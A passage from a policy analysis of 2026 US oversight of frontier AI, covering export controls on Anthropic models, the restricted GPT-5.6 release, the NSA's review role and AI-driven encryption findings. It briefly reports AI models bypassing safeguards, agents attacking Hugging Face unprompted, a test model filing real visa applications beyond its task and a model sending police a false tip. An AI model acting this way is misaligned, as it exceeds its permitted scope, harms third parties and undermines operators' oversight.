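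This evidence comes from Anthropic and a reviewer it chose, so it deserves some caution, but the company named the models it had tested, so its claim is fairly easy to check. The administration had a more general reason to worry, because someone who has bypassed a safeguard once may do it again with a more dangerous request. That would justify urgent testing, but it is a weaker reason to withdraw a model that had already been through government tests.

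A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear that the issue needed attention (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). But technical risk may not have been the only motive. According to The Decoder, another source told Axios that officials disliked what they saw as a "lack of seriousness" in how Anthropic released Fable. Politico's list of the officials who weighed in, which Transformer reproduces, includes nobody from CAISI. The seven people on it are Cairncross, Bessent, Lutnick, Jeffrey Kessler (who runs export controls at Commerce), and three White House aides.

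### How the controls ended

Technical staff became more involved after the models went offline. On Monday, June 15, CAISI's director, Chris Fall, joined Kessler and Cairncross in a meeting with senior Anthropic officials. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, to stop the behavior described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. If that account is accurate, CAISI's findings support lifting the controls but do little to justify having imposed them.

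Political pressure mattered too. Bessent and Wiles pushed Commerce to work with Anthropic on reopening access, according to Transformer. So the official who had taken Amazon's complaint and scolded Amodei over it was soon helping to restore access to the models.

On June 26 the government let around 100 organizations use Mythos again. It withdrew the controls entirely on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable returned to the public on July 1. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's X post about the withdrawal, in which he referred to the Bureau of Industry and Security's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. In export control, diversion means goods or technology reaching people who should not have them.

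Anthropic also made commitments to the government, some new and some restating existing work. It promised to give officials earlier access to important models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about significant bypasses, and supply computing power for their tests. Other developers could conclude from this that they should share more before a launch, or that they should be more hesitant to record a weakness that a rival or investor might take to the Treasury.

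### The restricted release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before its launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had meetings at the White House in early June. On June 24 Altman spoke to Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. Cairncross's office and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to limit the release to partners the government approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

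OpenAI complied, and on June 26 it opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company had expected it might have to stagger the release, but not that officials would approve each customer. WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reports that OpenAI executives said they sent the government a list and got feedback on it, but could not share details of how the White House made its choices.

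A source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Nobody had reported a particular flaw in the model. OpenAI judged that the strongest version was better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at reliably carrying out whole attacks, and that it fell short of the "critical" level in the company's safety framework.

CAISI did further testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer its questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the company could go ahead with the release, and GPT-5.6 went on general release on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after talks with the administration and called the government's technical abilities "impressive," according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). If he was sincere, testing probably shaped this release more than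 it had shaped the order against Anthropic. However, CAISI was no longer publishing its assessments, so outsiders cannot check his account.

A White House official denied that the government had given OpenAI permission to release GPT 5.6, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decided when and how widely to release their models (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). The official is probably right about the law, since Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing. But OpenAI had seen the government force a competitor's models off the market two weeks earlier, and it had publicly said that it did not want this kind of review to become the default. The official's position is also awkward because, if nobody formally gave or refused permission, OpenAI had no decision to appeal and Congress has none to examine.

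In May, the industry feared that voluntary review would turn into licensing. Something close to licensing happened in June, before the voluntary process existed.

### The Super Intelligence Force

In late September, after a series of breaches by AI models, Trump signed an accord with the heads of leading AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It endorsed outside audits and precautions against cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models acting in unintended ways. The accord is nonbinding, though Trump called it "morally binding."

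On October 4 Trump named the leaders of a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, whose name comes from his preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). None of the four leaders runs an office that tests frontier models, and neither Bessent nor Lutnick is among them.

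The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on October 15. That started a 120-day period, ending February 12, 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. In *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, Semafor's Gold (2026) reported that the force would also commission a study of AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, and model control and accountability. Sacks, a leading opponent of the May order, had joined the council earlier in the year, so he may help write the study.

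The force's first case involved a model that Anthropic was testing. Anthropic had disclosed that the model, which was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them. The force responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force's leaders warned they would not tolerate "delayed notification."

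### Whom companies must tell

The instruction did not establish which office should receive companies' reports. At the October 15 meeting, the task force assigned Michael, a Pentagon official, to design a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and bypassed safeguards. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices the next day, with channels for sharing information with all three. In late October, a company that wanted to comply could therefore write to a standards body, an intelligence agency or a civilian cyber agency while Michael worked on a separate system.

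The agencies' guidance is clearer about what to report. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent, without being told to, takes significant actions that compromise the limits or oversight its operator has set. The guidance also covers near-misses and incidents that affect no one outside the company. This is much broader than the state laws' definition of a critical safety incident. The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would almost certainly qualify as a control incident.

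These arrangements do not legally require companies to report anything. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, notes that the force has no statutory authority, the agencies' guidance is voluntary, and the first meeting discussed no new laws or rules. The administration has threatened to use existing law, however. Days after the accord, the Federal Trade Commission raised the possibility of legal action over unsafe AI products, and Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, describes a broader turn to legal liability to enforce safety. But the power to sue over a dangerous product does not oblige a company to report an incident, and it gives the company a reason not to.

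*White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) reports that task force officials, at a White House meeting on November 12, urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least 12 months so that companies would report critical incidents. The officials said the existing standards might discourage companies from sharing information. This advice to agencies would not stop a private plaintiff or a state prosecutor from using a candid report. Hoefer points out that the details that make a report useful, such as what failed and what engineers knew at the time, are also the ones a plaintiff would want.

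Even a legal duty to report would not help with incidents that a company has not noticed. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, so most of the delay came before the company noticed the incident.

### Speed, lobbying and the missing record

The best argument for disclosing to the president's office is that it can act quickly. No testing institute could have withdrawn a model within a day of hearing about a problem, and a regulator following ordinary procedure would probably have taken weeks. If Amazon had found a bypass that really gave the public Mythos's full abilities, a delay of weeks could have allowed serious harm.

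The White House can also bring in whichever departments a problem affects. A model that finds software flaws matters to banks, power companies, hospitals and the military, and no single agency knows all of them. This is a good reason for many agencies to respond to a disclosure, but a weaker one for many to decide what to do about it, as Bessent's dispute with Cairncross suggests. The White House did not always involve other departments. Kessler told a House committee in July that the controls on Mythos and Fable had gone through no interagency review and that the law required none (S&P Global (2026)).

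Lobbying is a more serious problem, because the short chain of command that lets the White House act quickly also makes it easy to influence. Sacks's call stopped an executive order, and Amazon's call led to the withdrawal of another company's product. Amazon may well have acted out of honest concern, and an office that receives disclosures should take warnings from outsiders. But a testing office would normally reproduce such a finding before anyone acted on it, while the result in the White House can depend on who calls first and which official answers.

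Frazier and Rozenshtein's main complaint is that the administration has no reliable way to work through disagreements about frontier AI, so policy depends on whoever spoke to the president last. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that members of Congress made a similar criticism in August, calling the administration's strategy "ad-hoc." The companies also want something steadier than informal dealings. OpenAI asked for a repeatable process, and Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

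The administration could fairly answer that Congress had passed no such statute and the models were arriving anyway. Officials had to improvise in June, but they could have kept a better record by writing down their evidence, even in a classified annex, and their reasons for approving one OpenAI customer over another. Without such a record, the courts and Congress would have little to review, even if they gained the stronger powers over these decisions that some critics want.

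## The National Security Agency

Before officials forced Mythos and Fable offline in June, Trump had already signed an order meant to set a standard procedure for such decisions. Executive Order 14409 told agencies to build a process for examining powerful models before their release, and it gave the NSA director the deciding role. The NSA has two jobs that sometimes conflict. It breaks into foreign networks to collect intelligence, and it protects the US government's most sensitive systems from foreign spies.

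### What section 3 of the order requires

Section 3 of the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is the part that matters for disclosure. It gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to do two things.

One task in the order was to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities, a secret way of testing how well a model can hack, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." Three officials share this work: the treasury secretary, the defense secretary (acting through the NSA's director) and the homeland security secretary (acting through the head of CISA). They must consult the White House chief of staff, the president's technology adviser and the commerce secretary (acting through the head of NIST). The order does not mention CAISI.

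The next sentence gives "such a determination" to the NSA's director. The only determination mentioned in the sentence before it is that of the threshold, so on a strict reading the director sets the threshold and the order does not specify who applies it. The usual reading, which Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) follows, is that the director decides which models meet the threshold. The drafters probably meant this, since somebody has to decide and they named no one else. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) pointed out that this gives the final decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body like NIST.

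The director must consult the national cyber director, the technology adviser and the head of CISA before deciding. The treasury and commerce secretaries are not on this second list. Commerce, which has the government's main civilian testers, therefore has a say in how the test is built but is not guaranteed one in the director's decision.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. It lets a developer ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for a limited time and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early. The order states the aims of promoting "secure innovation" and protecting critical infrastructure, but gives no criteria for choosing partners. The drafters may have had rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities in mind, because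 an earlier section directs CISA to help them get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate.

The executive order lets the government have a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners." Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) describes the period as 30 days before publication, but the release to partners and the public release can be weeks apart. Suppose a company plans to give a model to selected banks on September 1 and to everyone else on September 15. Under the order, the government's access could begin on August 2. If the 30 days were counted back from the public release, access would begin on August 16, and the banks would also have the model for the last two weeks. The order sets no minimum period, so a developer that offered two days would still be taking part. It also does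 not cover what happens if the testers need longer than 30 days.

The final clause of section 3 bars reading the section as authority for a mandatory license, preclearance or permit to develop or release a model. The clause limits only section 3, so it does not affect export-control law, which the Commerce Department used to restrict Mythos and Fable ten days after the signing.

All of this applies only to hacking. A model that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, but was mediocre at finding software flaws, would not be a covered frontier model. The order creates no equivalent for biological, chemical or nuclear risks, which the 2024 memorandum had divided among several agencies. The benchmark also measures ability rather than how a model behaves when nobody is directing it. OpenAI's agents had the skill to break into Hugging Face, and a good cyber test would have found it. People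 were surprised that the agents used that skill without being told to.

### From 90 days to 30

The draft that Trump declined to sign on May 21 allowed up to 90 days of access. The Next Web called the review mandatory and wrote that the draft would have given the government formal authority to evaluate models. That is hard to reconcile with the account by Frazier and Rozenshtein, who described a voluntary scheme with its own clause against licensing. The main change was probably the length of the review rather than its legal force.

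Breaking Defense reported that David Sacks, who had led the opposition to the draft, called the shorter period a "game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying their releases. That seems about right for the largest companies. OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to officials for roughly a month before its launch, with no framework in place. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that Google also gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before its July release.

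The government gave up time to act on what it found. Many security researchers give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, because writing, testing and distributing a patch is slow. If testers use a model to find hundreds of flaws in their first week, defenders will have about three weeks to act before the trusted partners get the model. The shorter period is easier to accept because the partners are supposed to be defenders too, but each additional organization with access increases the risk that someone could steal or misuse the model.

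### The framework that nobody published

A White House official said on August 3 that the voluntary framework "was complete by the deadline," according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Several large technology companies went to Washington the next day to review the framework. Forlini reported that the White House had no plans to make it public.

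The benchmark and the threshold are classified, but the framework was not, as The Next Web pointed out at the time. The official replied that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone." The administration can lawfully withhold many unclassified documents, at least until someone requests them. But this one was supposed to contain the terms on which agencies handle the models that companies lend them, including confidentiality, protection against theft by insiders, and permitted uses. Without those terms, outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA may only test a model it receives or may also use it for its own work.

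Developers outside the program also cannot easily volunteer for it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview and that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the framework published. The White House had told developers in August that the program would not include open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. This is an odd gap in a security program, because testing before release is more valuable for these models. A company can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have copied it.

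In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters a good deal to Britain because its institute tests many of the same models.

The NSA wanted more access than the framework offers. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in Maryland on August 27, "We want access to all the models." The order provides for access only to covered models. Kosiba did not name any companies or say whether any had given the agency an unreleased model, so his remark does not show what access the NSA already had.

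The agency has another way to get models. Defense One reports that a separate national security directive, also from June, told intelligence and defense agencies to form "deep, proactive partnerships" with industry and to give their staff the most advanced models without delay. The NSA might therefore both examine a company's model and use it as a customer.

### The lawsuit over the framework

On August 7, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works against authoritarian government, requested the framework from four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. The requests went to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, but not to the NSA. Protect Democracy sued the four agencies on September 1.

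Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) asks for the unclassified part of the arrangement: the text of the framework, who takes part and on what terms, how officials choose trusted partners, and the legal basis. It does not ask for the classified benchmark or threshold. The group argues that the information would lose its value within weeks, because officials apply the framework again with every new model. It also says that OpenAI and outside evaluators published long analyses of the Hugging Face attack within about six weeks, but researchers working on the same problem could not find out whether the government's review tests for it.

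In a supporting court filing, Protect Democracy (2026) quoted a commentator's warning that White House discretion could "harden into the permanent structure of frontier AI governance." This fear is reasonable because companies are arranging their launches around the framework, and after a few years Congress would find it awkward to replace it with something quite different.

The government responded quickly at first. By mid-September it had handed over 132 pages of records, though Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, judged that they revealed the framework only "very partly." The two sides then agreed on a narrower request. On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director, answering for all four agencies, said it was withholding all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information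 on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite the September agreement.

The refusal was still informative, because the government had to list what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) goes through the list:

| Records withheld | Dates | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The framework itself, seven pages | July 31 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, internal deliberation |
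| A draft executive order on AI security, seven pages | May 24 | Internal deliberation and related privileges |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming approved trusted partners, 46 pages | June 25 to September 17 | National security, the 2015 law, confidential business information |

The messages confirm that the government was clearing particular organizations for access to a covered model before release, and that it began doing so about five weeks before the framework was finished. The government said it withheld them because the names came from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director. So companies appear to propose partners and the White House appears to approve them, which matches what OpenAI executives described in June. The NSA may decide which models are covered, but nothing in the list suggests that the agency chooses who gets them.

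The government put forward the draft order as the record covering the framework's legal authority. This is a strange choice, since the draft predates the signed order by nine days. A White House lawyer may well have included a sound analysis in it, but nobody outside can check.

The national security ground is also puzzling. That exemption protects only properly classified information, and in August an official described the framework as unclassified. Officials may have classified it since, or decided that some passages reveal too much about the benchmark. In the second case they would normally release the rest, but they claimed in the letter that they could not reasonably separate out any part. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these claims.

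### Models rejected in private

On December 6, VandeHei (2026) reported for Axios in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down. VandeHei wrote that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models" and described this as in some ways "a secret regulatory regime."

The report doesn't name the models, their developers or the dates. VandeHei was describing scrutiny of unreleased models that the government had kept quiet, so "several" probably doesn't include the publicly known cases of Mythos and Fable, which officials pulled back, and GPT-5.6, whose release they limited. It is also unclear what "rejection" means. An official might have told a company that a model was too dangerous to release at all, or that it needed better safeguards first, which would be much more ordinary.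 VandeHei attributes the rejections to the administration and not specifically to the NSA, so the agency may have supplied the test results while the White House made the decision.

If the report is right, the bar on licensing has done little to prevent something similar. Section 3 gives nobody the power to reject a model, so officials would have had to rely on another law, such as export controls, or on the company's wish to stay on good terms with a government that is also a large customer. After June, a company would need little persuasion. Protect Democracy had complained of a "secret de facto regulatory regime" three months earlier, based only on the public cases.

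VandeHei did not know why the administration kept this quiet. It may have been embarrassed, as Trump has spoken against AI regulation throughout the year. The companies may have wanted silence too, because a developer preparing to sell shares would not want to tell investors that the government had turned down its next product.

### Why the NSA might be the right recipient

VandeHei calls the National Security Agency the only federal agency with the technical skill and staff to test top models and handle an unexpected encryption crisis. Tens of thousands of people work at its headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland, far more than at CAISI, and many of them use tools that are themselves highly classified.

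CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute also test top models, but they have to judge them mostly against what is publicly known about hacking. The NSA can also judge them against foreign intelligence services' capabilities and unpublished flaws. If a model independently found an attack that the NSA had believed only two governments possessed, the agency would recognize how serious that was, while a civilian tester might record it as just another successful attack.

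The agency can also test a model on networks that outsiders are not allowed to access, such as the classified systems that, according to Senator Warner, Mythos broke into. No civilian institute could have run that test without the NSA's networks and clearances.

An unreleased model with strong hacking ability is worth stealing, so the models and the results need secure storage. The NSA has secure buildings, isolated networks and vetted staff. In 2017, however, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools widely attributed to the agency, and attackers used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across Britain. Few civilian offices would be safer, but the leak is a reason to limit how many dangerous findings the agency stores.

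Keeping the benchmark secret has its own justification. Hickok (2026), who criticizes the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, concedes that a classified benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and cannot detect. A realistic test of hacking might have to use unpatched flaws, and publishing it would reveal them to everyone. Secrecy also keeps the scores meaningful, because developers could train a model on a public benchmark, either deliberately or because its questions had ended up in the training data.

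These arguments support having the NSA run a classified cyber test. They are much weaker as arguments for giving its director the final decision, since an agency can test a model and pass the result to someone else, as the 2024 memorandum required. They also don't address dangers outside the agency's field. The NSA's AI office, now called the Super Intelligence Security Center, is responsible for securing AI in national security systems and among defense contractors, which is far removed from protecting a rural hospital's network.

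### A label with no appeal

Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objected on the day of the signing that the first step of the voluntary scheme is involuntary. "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," he wrote in a post quoted by Breaking Defense. He said the NSA labels a model using a secret benchmark that its developer can neither see nor contest.

The text allows developers to ask whether a model is covered, but it does not require the director to wait for a request. In practice, though, the NSA cannot easily test an unreleased model that its developer does not share, so a company that stays out of the program can probably avoid the label until launch. After that, the agency can use the model like any other customer.

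The label carries no legal duties under section 3 either. The developer of a covered model may still refuse access and release the model the next day. Koopman's objection therefore matters only if the label has effects elsewhere, which it very likely does. A Commerce official considering export controls would want to know that the NSA had judged a model dangerous. If the label became public, banks and insurers would want to know too.

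The developer may not learn its score, because the agencies share assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate." In a June letter, Senator Budd's office interpreted the order as letting the NSA's director decide when to share them. The text makes the three agencies jointly responsible for sharing, but in practice an agency that holds the classified results can usually decide who sees them.

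Section 3 provides no set way to appeal for a company that thinks its score is wrong, and the order's closing provisions disclaim any right enforceable in court. The company could ask the same director to reconsider, or lobby the officials whom the director consults. It might also sue under another law if the label led to a concrete restriction. Anthropic could publicly rebut Amazon's report in June because it knew what Amazon's researchers had done. It could not have rebutted a secret test in the same way, because it would either not have known what the test contained or not have been free to describe it.

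The government could answer much of this objection without publishing anything. It could let a developer's cleared staff see the parts of the test that their model passed or failed, and it could have a second agency, perhaps the Energy Department's laboratories, rerun disputed results. Nothing in the order prevents either step. Only the participating companies know whether the framework already provides for them.

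### What Congress and the public can find out

Hickok correctly notes that the order does not include an unclassified summary for Congress, a role for the Government Accountability Office (Congress's auditor), or any way to get the criteria or results through freedom-of-information requests. These omissions matter less than they seem to, because the powers of Congress, its auditor and the Freedom of Information Act come from statutes, and a president cannot remove them by leaving them out of an order. The intelligence committees, for example, can still question the NSA's director in closed session.

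Hickok's worry has largely proved justified, however. Protect Democracy limited its request to unclassified material and sued to enforce it, but still did not get the framework. Within days of the order, the White House also told CAISI to stop publishing its own assessments, so the public lost its main official source of comparable information just as the secret process began.

Hickok compares AI testing with drug approval and vehicle safety, where agencies publish their criteria and courts can later review the records. The comparison works for publishing criteria but less well for publishing the tests themselves, because attackers can use a published exploit to break into systems the same day, whereas a published crash test doesn't help anyone cause a crash. Nuclear power might be a fairer comparison, since regulators publish safety requirements but keep plant security details secret.

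Hickok also objects that the order ignores privacy, although it gives an intelligence agency early access to systems trained on vast amounts of data about ordinary people. Access to a model does not by itself provide its training data or its users' conversations, so this danger seems fairly small during a test. It grows if the agency keeps using the model, which could help analysts search and connect information the NSA already holds. Kosiba said that people would always "double-, triple-check" that such use complied with the law. This will be hard to keep up if the agency uses the models to handle more material than people can read.

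### Attack and defense in one agency

When the NSA keeps a software flaw secret, it can use the flaw to spy on a foreign government, but everyone else who runs the same software, including American hospitals and banks, remains exposed. AI models worsen this conflict between spying and security. Breaking Defense notes that the newest models can find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, faster than defenders can fix them.

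Axios reported in April that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview even though its parent, the Defense Department, was calling the company a supply-chain risk. The New York Times later reported, according to Defense One, that the agency was using the model to test the defenses of US military networks and was also evaluating how well the model found weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

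CISA seems to have gotten Mythos later than the NSA did. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported in late April that the NSA and Commerce's testing institute had the model but CISA did not. According to an earlier account, CISA was already testing it, so the facts are uncertain. If Axios was right, the NSA, which has an interest in attack, had the model at least some weeks before CISA, the main civilian defender.

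The order partly addresses the problem through the Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House launched in July as GOLD EAGLE. Flaws that reach the clearinghouse enter the process of being fixed, but the order does not require the NSA to submit the flaws it finds in its own tests.

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in 2017, is an older procedure for such choices. Under it, several agencies weigh whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it for intelligence work. Section 3 doesn't mention this process. Even if the NSA applies it faithfully, a committee that can discuss flaws one by one will struggle to keep up when a model finds hundreds in a night.

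During the 30-day window, the government has the model and the trusted partners do not. This creates a temptation for the NSA, which could exploit any flaw the model finds before most defenders hear of it. The order makes access subject to "use" requirements, and the framework could forbid intelligence operations with a model provided for testing in a single sentence. It may already do so. No public evidence shows that the agency has misused a model it received for testing, and its December warning about encryption shows that it will sometimes tell defenders about a weakness it might have preferred to keep secret. Still, a company that has not read the terms has to trust the agency to show restraint when it decides what to disclose.

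### Publishing the threshold and keeping the test secret

De Mooy, another critic of the order, has proposed a compromise in which the government would publish its thresholds and the outcomes of its reviews but keep the content of the tests secret. The order could accommodate this because it requires a classified benchmarking process but does not expressly require that the threshold or the list of covered models be secret. The administration chose to classify the threshold and could presumably reverse that choice without a new order.

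How much a published threshold would reveal depends on how officials write it. Outsiders would learn almost nothing from a score of 70 on a secret test. A description in words, such as the ability to take over a well-defended company network without human help, would show companies and legislators what the government worries about without giving attackers a new technique. Developers already publish such descriptions in their safety frameworks. A company might tune a model to fall just below the threshold, but it would have to do so without seeing the test.

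Outcomes are a little more delicate, because announcing that an unreleased model is covered would reveal a company's plans and show foreign spies what to steal. The government could avoid most of this by waiting until the model's release, when its developer is usually advertising the same abilities. A model that officials rejected might never be released, so the rule would also need a fixed date, perhaps six months after the decision.

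A list of outcomes would let outsiders see whether the NSA had treated similar models from different companies alike, and how often the government had turned a model down. Their only current source on the latter is one sentence in Axios. The proposal would not give developers an appeal or stop the agency from exploiting a flaw.

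## The encryption findings of 2026 and proposals to classify AI results

Executive Order 14409 deals with models, which a government can test and a company can withdraw. In the second half of 2026, the NSA also had to deal with mathematical results that came out of testing such models. Results are harder to withdraw because people can write them down or remember them. The NSA asked companies to stop the research and has since drafted rules that could put some of the work under government control. It is not clear that the government could classify the discoveries, because the companies made them, not the government.

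### From private talks to a public warning

According to VandeHei, the affair began in the summer, when the administration and the leading AI companies started talking privately. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The disclosure therefore went to both an intelligence agency and a civilian testing office. VandeHei doesn't report which heard first or how much detail each received.

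Some of the companies' work on encryption was public. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described the attack on the HAWK signature scheme and a second attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in operation. Alongside the findings, Anthropic announced a test of models' code-breaking ability that it developed with universities in Zurich, Tel Aviv and Berlin, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*.

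The administration then asked the companies to pause their cryptography research. VandeHei reports that one fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work. The NSA also wanted any further research confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency, according to a New York Times report cited in Faisal (2026), *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*.

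VandeHei could not establish whether every company complied. In *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News, two anonymous sources said that all three companies had paused and that Google had nearly stopped its cryptography research in November. One of them said Anthropic had been on hold since October. The dates make this account more convincing, but the NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to Reuters.

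The secret lasted until November, when rumors began to spread, including false claims that someone had broken RSA, one of the oldest encryption methods still in wide use. On November 30 Anthropic published four papers about the mathematics behind post-quantum cryptography, the new encryption standards designed to withstand future quantum computers. One paper described a way for a quantum computer to attack two of these standards. Martin (2026) explained in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the attack would take many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three papers supported the standards' security.

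The NSA issued its warning two days later, sooner than even the companies had expected, according to VandeHei. It told operators of national security systems to list every place where they relied on vulnerable encryption, rank the risks and write post-quantum requirements into new purchases. It singled out firmware signatures, which let a device check that its built-in software is genuine, because they may be difficult or impossible to replace once the device is in service. Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and the AI developers, backed a faster transition to post-quantum cryptography the same day. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* quotes Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher, as saying that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare."

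In its press release, the NSA described a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. On the same day, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in question. Both statements can be true, since adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it years later. But few people outside the agencies could tell how worried to be. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, plunged, and shares in cybersecurity companies soared.

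On December 5, the government and the companies tried again with coordinated statements. The White House promoted a joint statement from OpenAI and Anthropic alongside one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. A US official told Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, "The world is not ending" (*The world is not ending*, 2026).

### What the companies found

The public had by then heard about three sets of findings and often mixed them up.

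| Findings | What they affect | What the companies released |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | A proposed signature scheme and a weakened cipher, neither in use | The findings |
| November 30, 2026 | Post-quantum standards, in theory only | Four papers |
| Private findings | Some encryption now in use | A general statement, without methods |

The private findings alarmed the NSA. In the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) posted, the two companies said the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. Fixing code therefore cannot remove them, and the remedy is to switch to encryption based on different mathematics. The companies added that the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards or immediately threaten the public.

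This account has some independent support. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms currently in use, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.

Nobody has shown that a model can read the world's encrypted traffic. VandeHei reported that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked it. Cryptographers call a system weakened, or even broken, when an attack takes less work than its designers promised, even if the remaining work is still far beyond anyone's means. The public does not know how much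 work an attack would still take in this case.

Neither the agencies nor the two companies have named the affected algorithms. NIST (2026), which sets the civilian encryption standards, said in a short statement on December 3 that it had assessed the research Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It urged organizations to speed up their transition to them. Soghoian (2026) pointed out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the statement appears to cover only the published papers. The companies had told CAISI months earlier, but it is unclear whether CAISI was free to tell the cryptographers elsewhere in NIST.

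### How the government classifies information

Presidents set most of the rules for classification by executive order. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, an authorized official may classify information only if the US government owns it, controls it, or produced it, directly or through someone else. The official must also expect that disclosing it would damage national security, and the information must concern one of several listed subjects, including cryptology and scientific matters related to national security.

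A private company's discovery normally fails the first test. Under President Carter's 1978 order, officials could not classify the product of private research unless the government had acquired a proprietary interest in it or the researchers had used classified information. The current order is less explicit, but its requirement of government ownership, production or control has much the same effect.

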